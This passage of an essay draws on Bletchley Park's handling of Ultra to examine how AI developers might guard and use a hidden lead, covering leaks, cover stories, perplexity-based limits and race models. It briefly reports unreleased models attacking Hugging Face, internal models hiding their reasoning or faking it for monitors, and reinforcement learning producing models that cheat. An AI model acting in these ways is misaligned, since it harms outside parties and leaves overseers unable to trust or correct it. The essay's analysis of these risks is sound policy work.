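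If leaks come mostly from people, the number of people who know a secret could matter more than the number of firms that hold it. Suppose a company where 1,000 people know a secret has a 3% chance of exposing it each month, and that the chance shrinks in proportion to the number who know. With 50 people the monthly chance is 0.15%, and five such companies would have a 91% chance of keeping a common secret for a year. A single company where 1,000 people know would have a 69% chance.

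But the assumption is generous. A smaller group leaks less by accident, but each member knows more, and it took only one man, John Cairncross, to pass Bletchley Park decrypts to the Soviet Union. The AI agents that replace staff need access to the same code, so an intruder who takes over their accounts gets that access too.

Aschenbrenner also points to trading firms such as Jane Street, which keep their edge even though people in the business told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could destroy it. Jane Street is an awkward example because in April 2024 it sued the hedge fund Millennium and two traders who had moved there, accusing them of taking a valuable strategy. The court proceedings revealed that the strategy involved options in India. The parties settled that December. Trading firms also commonly pay departing employees not to join competitors for months, a restriction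 that Californian AI companies can't easily impose.

He does not think private companies can hold out against a determined state. Situational Awareness reports a security expert's estimate that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably steal a finished model if it made that its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10%. A government can vet staff intrusively, threaten them with prison, and put data centres behind military guards with no connection to outside networks. Situational Awareness argues that companies won't do this alone because a firm that accepts a 10% slowdown for better security falls behind firms that don't.

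The formula supports him on that last point. If five firms share a secret and each has a 3% chance of leaking it in any month, the secret has a 16% chance of surviving a year. If one firm cuts its risk to 1%, that chance rises only to 21%, but if all five do, it rises to 55%. A firm with a secret of its own gets the full benefit of its precautions, since the same cut raises the chance from 69% to 89%. The problem is therefore worst for secrets that the industry holds in common.

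A government project would restore much of what Bletchley had, including criminal penalties for leaks, no competing employer at home and one authority to decide when to use or reveal a capability. It would not prevent independent discovery abroad or keep out every spy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, was one of several spies who gave the Soviets details of the atomic bomb. A project that absorbed the leading companies would also put all their methods in one place, where one spy could reach more than at any single firm today.

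Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, ranks two ways to centralise above private companies on security, with a national project first and a joint project of the United States and its allies second. He prefers the joint project because it would cost each member less and include the countries that make the chips, and its American hosts could run its security. He admits that strict security would drive away staff because they would have to work in windowless rooms without their phones and get permission to travel.

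Belfield also notes that a national project could hide the start of a training run better than a joint one, which would have to tell allies when the run began and how much computing it used. He counts this in the joint project's favour, since some of the same information could go to adversaries, who would then have less reason to fear a surprise attack. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate an American national project low for the risk of misuse by outsiders, since fewer people could get hold of the models, but high for the risks of war and of a government using AI to entrench itself. They rate the present arrangement of lightly regulated companies high for misuse and medium for the other two risks. They want neither, and argue for building the means to halt AI development internationally.

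## Which Bletchley lessons about keeping a secret still hold?

A company or government project with a hidden lead in AI could copy the habits that protected Ultra. Some would work as well as they did in 1943, but others would be burdensome and add little protection, because the Allies adopted them to keep an advantage that Germany could have ended by changing its ciphers.

### Tell few people, and hide where the product came from

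The Ultra rules protected one fact, that Bletchley was reading Enigma, and a short list of recipients was enough because few commanders had to act on the decrypts. Rivals already assume that a leading AI developer has better models than it sells, so the fact that it is ahead is the least valuable part of its secret. The model's weights, the methods behind it and the specific discoveries made with it are worth more.

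The Ultra rules suit model weights best. A thief who copies the weights has the whole model, but staff can use the model without holding a copy. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, describes 38 ways to steal weights. It advises developers to keep every copy on a few closely watched systems and to reduce the number of people with access.

Methods are harder to confine, because researchers learn from each other's experiments. Secrecy can also make it harder for a team to get resources. In October 1941 Turing, Welchman and two colleagues wrote directly to Churchill because they were short of clerks and typists and couldn't make the responsible officials see how much the work mattered. Churchill told his staff to give them all they wanted, with extreme priority. A team inside an AI company that can't tell its colleagues what it has found may have the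 same trouble getting chips.

A developer can easily share a model's findings without giving away the model itself, unless customers can query the model directly and train another on its answers. The developer should therefore limit access to weights, methods and unpublished findings, but it needn't put much effort into hiding its lead.

### Supply an innocent explanation for success

The Allies sent scouting planes over Rommel's supply ships as cover, which worked because the Germans trusted their ciphers. AI developers, by contrast, already suspect each other, and most of their advantages would survive discovery. A cover story is worth the trouble only for the few advantages that discovery would ruin, such as a broken cipher or an accurate guess at how one negotiator will behave.

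In peacetime a cover story also deceives people who have a right to the truth. In 2013 Reuters reported that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration passed tips from intercepts and informants to police, who then recreated the investigation from another starting point, such as a traffic stop. Agents called this "parallel construction", and it is almost exactly the method the Allies used in the Mediterranean. The agency defended it as a legal way to protect sources, but defendants could not challenge evidence they had never heard of.

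Companies that invented explanations would run into similar trouble. American patent law requires the named inventor to be a person who conceived the invention, so a firm that credited a hidden model's discovery to one of its chemists could lose the patent. Investors could sue a firm that gave a false account of where its profits came from. Saying nothing is usually lawful and nearly as useful, so most AI developers should do that instead.

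### Assume that rivals are reading your secrets too

While the Allies were reading Enigma, the German navy's codebreaking service, the B-Dienst (short for *Beobachtungsdienst*, "observation service"), was reading Allied messages. From early 1942 it broke much of Naval Cypher No. 3, which the British, American and Canadian navies shared to control Atlantic convoys.

The cipher had two stages. An operator looked up each word in a book that gave it a four-digit number, then subtracted a number from a long random table, digit by digit and without borrowing. Suppose the word's number is 4821 and the table's number is 3175. The operator sends 1756, which means nothing without the table. But if another operator uses the same place in the table for a word numbered 6048, he sends 3973. Subtracting the second message from the first gives 8883, the same result as subtracting 6048 from 4821, because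 the random number cancels out. The codebreaker then knows the difference between two entries in the book. The more messages the three navies sent, the more often they reused parts of the table.

The B-Dienst could sometimes read as much as 80% of the messages it intercepted in this cipher, though only about a tenth in time for U-boats to act on them. In March 1943 these decrypts helped Dönitz gather his boats against convoys HX 229 and SC 122, which together lost 22 ships. According to *German Intelligence on Allied Convoys in the Atlantic*, a chapter of a US Navy history, the Germans always had "a reasonably clear picture" of the convoys.

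Ultra eventually revealed the leak, because decrypted orders to U-boats contained information that the Germans had most likely learned from Allied signals. *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5*, from the same history, dates the first fears to February 1943 and the proof to May, when analysts studied convoy HX 237. The Germans went on reading the cipher until 10 June. In September the Americans began to fear that the Germans had compromised its replacement too, and they later confirmed it.

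Each navy was therefore skilled at breaking ciphers but slow to suspect its own. An organisation chart from the Naval History and Heritage Command shows the German navy's cipher security and radio interception in separate sections. An organisation that wants to know whether its secrets are safe should let its best attackers try to steal them.

This lesson applies to AI at least as strongly as it did to Ultra. A developer that overlooks a theft will overestimate its lead and make bad decisions. Suppose it believes it is eight months ahead and pauses for six months to make its model safer. If a rival with similar computing power copied its latest model a month ago, the pause will leave the developer five months behind. The developer could test for leaks by planting small, harmless mistakes in its internal documents and watching for a rival to repeat them, as mapmakers have long drawn fake streets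 to catch copyists.

### Coventry, and what historians make of it

Churchill did not sacrifice Coventry to protect Ultra, although the best-known story about protecting the source is that he did. On the night of 14 November 1940, German bombers wrecked the centre of the city and killed more than 500 people. Winterbotham wrote in 1974 that Bletchley had learned the target's name that afternoon, and that Churchill had decided not to evacuate the city because an evacuation would have endangered the source.

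The records don't support the story that Churchill let Coventry be bombed to protect Ultra. Bletchley had read a message about a large raid called Moonlight Sonata, but it gave neither a date nor a target that the British could identify. Air intelligence officers thought London was the most likely target. A captured airman had mentioned Coventry and Birmingham, but for a slightly later date. On the afternoon of 14 November 1940, British listeners found that the radio beams guiding German bombers crossed over Coventry, a clue that did not come from Enigma. Churchill had set out for the country but turned back because he expected the raid on London, and he waited there on the roof of the Air Ministry. That night the RAF bombed German airfields, flew more than a hundred fighter sorties, and tried to jam the beams but failed.

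The story's logic is also weak. If Churchill had wanted to warn Coventry, the beams would have given him an excellent cover story. He might still have decided that evacuating a large city in a few hours would do more harm than good.

### The dispute over the U-boat tankers

In 1943 the Allies argued about whether to give up a military gain to protect Ultra. Germany had a small fleet of submarine tankers that refuelled other U-boats in remote parts of the Atlantic. According to an unsigned article on the website Weapons and Warfare, there had been 390 refuellings by May 1943, and each refuelling kept a U-boat at sea for 62 days on average. Decrypts sometimes gave the meeting places. According to HistoryNet, such messages went by teleprinter to the Royal Navy's Submarine Tracking Room, under Rodger Winn, and to its American equivalent, where Kenneth Knowles worked.

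The Americans wanted to send aircraft carriers to the German submarines' meeting places. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of the Atlantic* recounts that the US Navy created the Tenth Fleet in May 1943 to coordinate its scattered efforts against submarines. The navy also had new small carriers. The British worried that the Germans would not believe that several encounters in empty ocean were luck. Admiral Dudley Pound, the head of the Royal Navy, warned his American counterpart, Ernest King, that losing Ultra could raise shipping losses by 50 to 100%.

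Pound's figure allows a rough calculation. If U-boats sink 300,000 tons a month and Bletchley would need six months to recover from a change of cipher, losing Ultra would add 900,000 to 1.8 million tons to the losses, or about 210 to 420 ships. If attacking one tanker adds 5% to the chance of losing Ultra, the expected loss is 10 to 20 ships, which is a lot for one tanker. If it adds 1%, the expected loss is two to four ships, and the attack looks worthwhile. Both percentages are invented, but reasonable admirals could reach opposite conclusions just by disagreeing about that number. After May, U-boats sank far fewer ships, so losing Ultra would have done less damage and the American case grew stronger.

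The Americans went ahead that summer, and the Allies sank nine of the twelve tankers and minelayers then at sea. The Germans became suspicious but again concluded that Enigma was secure. This doesn't prove that the Americans had judged the risk correctly, because a bad gamble can succeed. The decrypts may deserve less credit than they usually get. *WWII Myths* (2012), a blog post, quotes the historian Clay Blair, who accepts the nine sinkings but calls it a myth that Enigma decrypts caused them. Three of the tankers sank in one week in July in the Bay of Biscay, which U-boats had to cross and Allied aircraft were already patrolling.

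### When an AI developer should hold back

Axelrod and Iliev's timing model implies that giving up a gain makes sense only if taking it would noticeably raise the chance of losing the advantage. Most uses of a better AI model don't noticeably raise that chance.

An intelligence agency with one unknown software flaw is in Pound's position, since any attack that uses the flaw may show the victim what to repair. But keeping the flaw secret also leaves the agency's own side exposed. The US National Security Agency reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years and told the company only after losing control of the tool that exploited it. Microsoft released a repair in March 2017, and unknown hackers published the tool in April. In May a criminal program called WannaCry used the tool to spread around the world. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts,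 not all of which had installed the repair.

An AI model that finds thousands of security flaws would make the choice between keeping a flaw secret and disclosing it come up far more often. The case for secrecy is strongest when only the opponent uses the flawed equipment, and weakest when everybody runs the flawed software.

### What silence cost after the war

The British kept quiet after 1945 partly because other governments still used similar cipher machines. The secrecy hurt historians and the people who had done the work.

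Tommy Flowers, the Post Office engineer who built Colossus, burned his drawings on orders. The government dismantled eight of the ten machines and moved the other two to the peacetime codebreaking agency. When Americans unveiled their ENIAC computer in February 1946, the world believed it was the first large electronic computer, and Flowers could not say otherwise. He later recalled that the Bank of England had refused him a loan to build a similar machine because it did not believe such a machine would work. The government released photographs of Colossus only in 1975.

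The damage to British computing was probably smaller than this suggests, because people took the knowledge with them. Max Newman, who ran the section that used Colossus, went to the University of Manchester, whose engineers in 1948 ran the first program stored in an electronic computer's memory.

Historians could not get round the ban this way. In October 1977 Patrick Beesly, Jürgen Rohwer and Knowles presented the papers in *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* at the US Naval Academy, more than thirty years after the battles they discussed. Beesly had been deputy head of the Admiralty's submarine plotting room, Knowles had held the matching American post, and Rohwer was a German historian. The Coventry story was partly a product of secrecy, since Winterbotham published it before anyone outside the government could check it against the decrypts.

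### Why silence costs more with AI

These losses were real, but none put anyone in danger. A Bombe could not escape and attack a company that had never heard of it, as OpenAI's unreleased models attacked Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility extends to its own use of its models.

Mills's sources also say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Bletchley did not have this problem. A developer that keeps such a model secret may be mistaken about what the model is doing, and it has shut out independent researchers who might have noticed. Some people told Mills that companies should keep their best models in-house and sell only products made with them. That would keep the models away from criminals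 but would not solve this problem.

*Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020), a study of American defence policy, warns that secrecy can also lead to war, because an adversary who doesn't know about a weapon may be overconfident and use force. Like Green and Long, Mahnken would weigh how easily the adversary could counter the weapon, but he also asks how easily its owner could make the next advance. An AI developer whose next model is nearly ready therefore has less to lose from disclosure than Bletchley had.

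### OpenAI publishes its scores

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's perplexity scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He proposed that developers agree not to pass certain levels until they can better understand and monitor AI.

A language model works by assigning probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word. To measure perplexity, the developer takes text that the model has not seen in training and notes the probability *p* that it gave to each token that really came next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over all *N* tokens:

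*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*,

and perplexity is e^*L*. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the published figures. The second and third columns below follow from the first if OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI reports at that level |
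|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | GPT-4, which could reason usefully step by step |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Over 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | A stream of answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.0 | About 50% | Not yet known |

A rise from 40% to 47% seems too small to separate GPT-4 from a machine that settles old conjectures. Pachocki said it would have been hard to foresee which abilities would appear at which level. He expects more abilities to appear at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know which.

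Developers normally treat such figures as trade secrets, as Hindustan Times notes. Pachocki wrote that publishing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but that shared safety measures were more urgent. He expects AI to help find major improvements in the first stage of training as early as 2027, too fast for monitoring methods to keep up. Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for publishing the figures despite the real disadvantage to itself, and called on Anthropic and Google to do the same.

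I think OpenAI helped its competitors moderately by publishing these scores. It measured its models on a held-out sample of its own code, so a competitor without that code cannot run the same test on its own model. But competitors did learn that OpenAI's scores improved steeply in 2026, and that the company credits this mainly to long-term research and computing and only partly to automation. From this they can infer where money might be well spent. OpenAI kept the methods to itself, as it had when it published its mathematical results.

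The same private data makes the measure awkward to use as a common limit. Microsoft's AI chief shares Mowshowitz's doubts about comparing companies' scores, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki accepts this difficulty and that nobody knows the lowest achievable score. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he also did not specify what safety milestone would let developers pass a limit, or who would check that they had met it.

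A low perplexity can also hide an important mistake. If a model gives the correct token a 1% chance at the one step that matters in a 1,000-token text, that step adds only 4.6/1,000, or about 0.005, to the log-perplexity. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a certain kind of model confidently copies a long enough sequence, it must copy another one wrongly, even though its log-perplexity on that other sequence tends to zero as the sequence gets longer.

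The most serious objection to the perplexity score is that it leaves out later training and step-by-step reasoning, which by Mowshowitz's reading account for nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. A limit on perplexity alone would let companies keep pushing reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that Mills's sources blame for models that cheat. Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with other measurements. Even alone, perplexity is a better measure than a chip count because it also captures gains from better training methods.

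### Does knowing make a race safer?

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known model of this question. Each team has a skill drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus *s* builds the AI first. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, so *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

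Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. The follower prefers this to letting the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it, whenever *s* is above Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level no higher than Δ/*e*. With *e* = 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

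Solving the model for two teams with *e* = 0.5, and averaging over their possible skills, gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Skills from 0 to 0.5 | Skills from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 78% | 19% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 23% |

Dropping every precaution helps a team as much as one extra point of skill, so cutting corners matters more than skill in the left-hand column and less in the right-hand one. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that information makes races more dangerous, and teams that know nothing are indeed the safest in both columns. But developers know roughly how good their own models are, so races with hidden leads belong in the middle row. Publishing everyone's scores would move the race to the bottom row. That would make it safer where cutting corners matters more, because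 a leader who sees a wide gap can take precautions and still win, but slightly more dangerous where skill matters more.

The model also leaves out agreements, which are Pachocki's reason for wanting the scores. Developers can't keep to a common limit unless they can tell who has reached it.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom worried that sharing AI research would narrow the gap between competitors and leave a careful leader less time for safety. He favoured partial openness, in which outsiders can contribute to safety work and oversee a project's plans. OpenAI's scores fit this fairly well, since they show how far its models have come without revealing how to build them.

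Rival governments will read the scores too. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could persuade other states that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They think this would be easier while those states doubt that America is on course for overwhelming superiority. Published scores that suddenly start rising faster could remove some of that doubt, even if the company that published them was arguing for a limit.

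## Which Bletchley lessons about using a secret still hold?

Keeping Ultra secret was worth the trouble only because commanders could act on it. Sometimes they could not, because they lacked the means or permission, or had misread a message.

### Crete and the limits of foreknowledge

On 20 May 1941 German parachute and glider troops attacked Crete, where the New Zealand general Bernard Freyberg commanded about 42,000 Allied soldiers. The British already knew the outline of the plan from a decrypt of 6 May, which named the three airfields the Germans meant to seize (Maleme, Retimo and Heraklion) and gave 17 May as the probable date for completing preparations. On 13 May Bletchley sent Freyberg a longer summary, worded as if a spy had obtained German documents in Athens.

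The Germans had more than 1,800 casualties on the first day and had not secured an airfield. That night the New Zealand battalion on the hill above Maleme withdrew because its commander wrongly believed that the Germans had overrun two of his companies. German transport aircraft began landing fresh troops there the next day, and the Allies gave up Crete on the night of 31 May. *The Fall of Crete 1941* (Bliss, 2006) puts British and Commonwealth losses, excluding the navy and the Greeks, at 1,751 dead and 12,254 prisoners, and German casualties at almost 6,500.

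An official telegram sent after the battle of Crete blamed the enemy's "complete superiority in the air" (printed in NZETC's *Documents Relating to New Zealand's Participation in the Second World War 1939–45*). On 2 May, New Zealand's prime minister had warned Churchill that Crete had six Hurricane fighters and seventeen obsolete aircraft against more than 800 German planes, and that the troops evacuated from Greece had no artillery (same collection). Richter's *Operation Mercury, the Invasion of Crete* (2013) adds that the first bombing wrecked the telephone network and that some battalions had only one radio. The RAF also opposed blowing up the Maleme runway because it hoped to use it again.

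Historians still argue about Freyberg's part. He left the ground west of Maleme unguarded, and German parachutists landed there almost unopposed. Antony Beevor, who wrote a history of the battle, thinks Freyberg misread Ultra as a warning of an invasion by sea and kept too many men near the beaches. Freyberg's son Paul replied in a 1991 letter to The Spectator, *The truth about Crete*. In his account, Archibald Wavell, the British commander in the Middle East, told Freyberg the true source of his intelligence on 30 April and forbade him to act on anything known from Ultra alone. Freyberg later warned that he could not hold Crete unless he could move troops to the airfields. Wavell refused, saying the authorities in England would rather lose the island than endanger Ultra.

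If that is right, Crete is a much better example than Coventry of a real sacrifice to protect the source. The evidence is incomplete, though. Paul Freyberg had a letter from Wavell dated 8 May, but he does not say he had the letter refusing the move, and he relied partly on what his father told him shortly before his father died.

Lenihan (2016), in *The Battle of Crete 1941*, finds some support for Freyberg's son in a court of inquiry report, which mentions an alternative deployment at Maleme that Freyberg never carried out. But Lenihan doubts that Ultra was as good as either side of the debate assumes. The summary of 13 May forecast an invasion by 30,000 to 35,000 men, and about 22,000 came. Freyberg received no decrypt showing how badly the first day had gone for the Germans, when a counter-attack might have worked best. Lenihan can confirm Freyberg's receipt of only three Ultra messages.

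Lenihan concludes that the battle would have gone the same way without Ultra. That is probably too strong, since Hinsley thought Ultra at least helped to make the victory disastrous for German parachute forces. NZHistory's *The Controversies* warns against blaming a misread signal for the failure of the counter-attack at Maleme, because two battalions might not have been enough even if they had started on time. Ralph Bennett, a Hut 3 officer who wrote some of the signals to Freyberg, regarded the use of the intelligence as the main point in dispute, but he also concluded that winning battles takes force as well as foreknowledge. A better reading of the decrypts might have put more men at Maleme, but it could not have supplied fighters or radios.

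An AI developer needs the equivalent of those fighters, above all computing power. If firm A's secret model does 1.5 times as much useful work per chip as firm B's, but B can spare twice as many chips, B gets a third more done on tasks that both models can do (2 against 1.5). A's lead then helps only on tasks that B's model cannot do. A also needs data and authority. Its model may find a flaw in a hospital's software, for example, but only the hospital can install the repair.

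The lesson that knowledge needs strength behind it also holds for AI, with one large difference. Ultra could not supply Freyberg with fighter aircraft, but a good model can write the software that a short-staffed team needs. In work done entirely on computers, an AI lead supplies some of the strength as well as the knowledge.

### From decrypt to decision

Hut 3 did its job badly at first. It started sending signals to Cairo in March 1941 and averaged no more than one a day for the first month. Its officers were mostly young academics who knew little about armies. According to an internal history that Lenihan quotes, they chose messages haphazardly and failed to separate what a German had written from what they had inferred. Recipients could not tell how far to trust a signal.

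Hut 3 eventually fixed this with a routine. A senior colleague checked each translation. An army or air force adviser then looked up every unit, officer and place name in a card index, which could reveal that an obscure supply officer belonged to a division nobody had expected in the area. The adviser could add an explanation but had to mark it as comment. Finally, a duty officer chose the recipients and gave the signal a priority of one to five Zs.

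The Admiralty's Operational Intelligence Centre did a related job for the war at sea. The Admiralty could give orders directly to ships, so its intelligence officers worked close to the people who gave those orders. Deutsch describes how the centre collected decrypts, bearings on enemy radio signals, air photographs, sightings and agents' reports. In its Submarine Tracking Room, Rodger Winn kept a plot of every U-boat and guessed where each would go next.

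A good organisation can still fail at the last step, when a commander decides how to act on the intelligence. On 4 July 1942 Dudley Pound, the head of the Royal Navy, feared that the battleship *Tirpitz* was about to attack convoy PQ 17 on its way to Russia. Norman Denning, the centre's expert on German surface ships, thought she was still in harbour, partly because no decrypt had warned the U-boats to keep clear of her. When Pound asked, Denning could not be certain, and Pound ordered the convoy to scatter. *Tirpitz* had not sailed to attack it. U-boats and aircraft attacked the scattered ships, and the convoy lost 24 merchant ships in all.

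AI output needs this kind of handling even though it arrives in plain English. The volunteers who maintain curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, have received AI findings both with and without it. In autumn 2025 a security researcher, Joshua Rogers, ran AI tools over curl's code and sent in a list of suspected faults, which led to about 50 corrections. He had used good tools and knew how to judge what they produced. In the same year, people hoping for rewards flooded the project with plausible AI-written reports and left the judging to the volunteers. Fewer than one in twenty security reports turned out to be real, and Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, ended the rewards in January 2026.

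Governments have struggled to turn time saved into results. About 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant in late 2024 and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade, published in 2025, did not find robust evidence that such savings had raised productivity. Most of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed saw no gain either. Most of this evidence concerns models weaker than today's best, and the tools may be part of the problem.

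A developer with a hidden lead faces this problem more acutely than Bletchley did, because its agents produce far more than people can read. Bletchley had thousands of staff to handle its decrypts, but people at Anthropic see only a tiny share of even the transcripts its monitors flag. Models can do some of the work Hut 3 did, such as sorting and summarising, and can also check proofs, but someone still has to decide what to act on.

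### The Ardennes and reliance on one source

On 16 December 1944 about 200,000 German troops attacked thinly held American lines in the Ardennes, a hilly forest region of Belgium and Luxembourg. About 19,000 Americans died in the fighting that followed. Hitler had banned radio messages about the plan, so no decrypt gave the date or the place. Forrest Pogue, a US Army historian, recalled that nobody warned the commander of the American First Army, who kept preparing an attack for 19 December.

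Ultra had revealed a good deal about German preparations for the Battle of the Bulge. In late October a decrypted message called for volunteers who knew English and American idiom, for a special operation in the west. By 1 December Bletchley knew that SS units were observing radio silence. The Allies learned of strict German orders to save fuel, but thought the Germans were running out when they were stockpiling for the attack. The Allies also mistook a new panzer army for a reserve to be used against their own coming offensive. Military History Visualized's *[Battle of the Bulge] Why were the Allies surprised?* quotes a passage in which Pogue describes both mistakes.

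Oscar Koch, intelligence chief of General Patton's Third Army, was not deceived by the build-up, according to RealClearHistory's *Bulge Was an Abysmal Allied Intel Failure* (2017). Some people in Hut 3 had also grown suspicious, partly because of heavier railway traffic. Peter Calvocoressi, who had headed Hut 3's air section, later told a former colleague that Eisenhower's headquarters had not heard their suspicions because Hut 3 was reluctant to draw broad conclusions, which it regarded as the headquarters' job. Hut 3's separation of fact from comment, which had cured its early faults, thus helped keep a useful opinion from the people who needed it.

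Deutsch blames over-reliance on Ultra, which led staffs to ignore other adequate signs. A little arithmetic shows how that can happen to sensible people. Suppose an officer puts the chance of a German attack at 20%, and believes that Ultra would reveal nine attacks in ten. If Ultra reports nothing, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2%.

But if the enemy is keeping off the radio, and Ultra would reveal only three attacks in ten, the chance of an attack should fall only to about 15%. The reasoning is the same in both cases, and the officer's mistake is to rely on Ultra's past record when the enemy has stopped using the radio. Pogue noted that the Allies were better prepared for a second German attack on 31 December, for which they had some Ultra.

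The lesson applies to any organisation that depends on one AI model, including the model's developer. A developer that uses its best model to review its code and monitor its agents may take a lack of warnings as good news. If the model cannot detect a kind of fault, or has learned to hide one, a lack of warnings is much weaker evidence than the model's record suggests. Using a different developer's model helps less than it seems to. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues found that on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

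A hidden lead makes the problem harder because no outsider has tested the model and no other model is as good. The owner's best protection is a check that doesn't rely on another model, such as an experiment, a formal proof or an expert's review.

Customers can also lose their supplier. When export controls led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, any business that had built its work around either model had to find another at once. Axios reports that Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, sells a system that switches between publicly available models and advertises it as free of that risk. Even if the system matches Mythos, as Sakana claims, it still depends on good models staying on sale. An organisation should keep a second supplier and practise switching to it, much as the Admiralty kept up its direction finding when Ultra was going well.

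### Steering convoys around danger

Ultra helped Allied convoys most by letting them avoid battles. Dönitz strung his U-boats in a line across a convoy's likely path. The first boat to see the convoy followed it and reported by radio, and headquarters called in the others for a joint attack. Headquarters also sent the orders to form the line by radio. Once Bletchley had read them, Winn's staff plotted the line and the Admiralty sent the convoy a new course.

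The detour usually added little time. Suppose twelve U-boats wait 20 miles apart, covering about 240 miles of a 1,000-mile line that convoys might cross at any point. A convoy that doesn't know where they are has roughly one chance in four of running into them. If it passes 150 miles to one side at the halfway point of a 1,000-mile leg, it travels 2 × √(500² + 150²), or 1,044 miles. At nine knots, the extra 44 miles take about five hours.

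Deutsch reports that the Germans attacked only one of some fifty North Atlantic convoys during about two months in 1941 when Bletchley read the naval traffic freely, but that one group of six U-boats intercepted five of six westbound convoys in May and June 1942, when Bletchley could not read the U-boats' traffic. The contrast exaggerates Ultra's effect, because the Germans had more submarines by 1942 and were reading Allied signals themselves. By early 1943, so many U-boats were at sea that steering a convoy around one patrol line could take it into the next.

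Early access for defenders applies the same idea to software. AI Frontiers argued for it in 2025, and developers have since tried it. Early in 2026, Anthropic spent two weeks using Claude Opus 4.6 to search the Firefox browser's code for security flaws. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, accepted 22 of the results as security flaws and rated 14 of them high-severity.

In April Anthropic gave the stronger Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, but did not release it to the public. Mozilla said a version of Firefox released that month fixed 271 flaws the model had found. Anthropic reported thousands of serious flaws altogether, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

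Mozilla's figures are more convincing than Anthropic's, because Mozilla's own engineers had to write the repairs. Anthropic had a product to promote, and when it announced the programme, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired. Finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them. A count of repairs also doesn't measure how many attacks they prevented. That would take a comparison like the one for convoys, such as how often criminals break into programs that defenders had searched and into similar programs that they had not.

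Software repairs also reveal more to the enemy than convoy routing did. A U-boat crew that found no convoy learned hardly anything, since most patrols found nothing anyway. A repair is public, so attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out the flaw, and use it against everyone who has not updated. Secrecy therefore matters between finding a flaw and releasing its repair, and after that speed matters more. Browsers and phones that update themselves gain most from early access, while old hospital equipment may gain nothing or even end up worse off.

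With that limit, this is one of the best Bletchley lessons for AI. A developer who follows it can use a hidden lead to protect people who do not know the model exists.

### Waiting for the decisive moment

The Allies used Ultra nearly every day, with cover to hide the source, though people often suppose they saved it for great occasions. A better example of saving an advantage is the Double Cross system, in which the British security service controlled the German spies in Britain. For years these double agents sent Berlin reports that were mostly true but harmless, so that the Germans would trust them.

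In June 1944 the British used the Germans' trust in Juan Pujol, a Spanish double agent codenamed Garbo. He told the Germans that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. The Germans kept strong forces there for weeks. Ultra let the Allies see whether the enemy believed the story.

Waiting to use the agents for a major lie made sense because their credibility grew with each true report and would probably collapse after the lie. Only the landing in France justified that loss. An ordinary lead in AI, by contrast, usually shrinks as rivals catch up, and using it does little to shorten its life, so under the timing model it is best to use it at once.

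Suppose followers close a tenth of the remaining gap each month and the lead's value falls in proportion. After a year the lead is worth 28% of what it was, so an opportunity to use it then must be more than three and a half times as good as today's to break even. Waiting also gives up everything the model could have earned or discovered in the meantime.

If leads compound, a developer may be wise to withhold a model from customers, but it should then use the model as much as it can for its own research.

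Bletchley's advice about using a secret still applies to the few advantages that discovery would ruin, such as an unknown flaw in a system that only one opponent uses. It also applies to a false source that an opponent has come to trust, as the Germans trusted the double agent Garbo. But even an unknown flaw may not stay secret for long if rivals' models can find it too.

To win the war, the Allies also had to hide Ultra from the Germans only until Germany surrendered. After that, they kept what they had won with it whether or not the Germans found out. By late 1944, they could estimate from the map how much longer they had to keep the secret.

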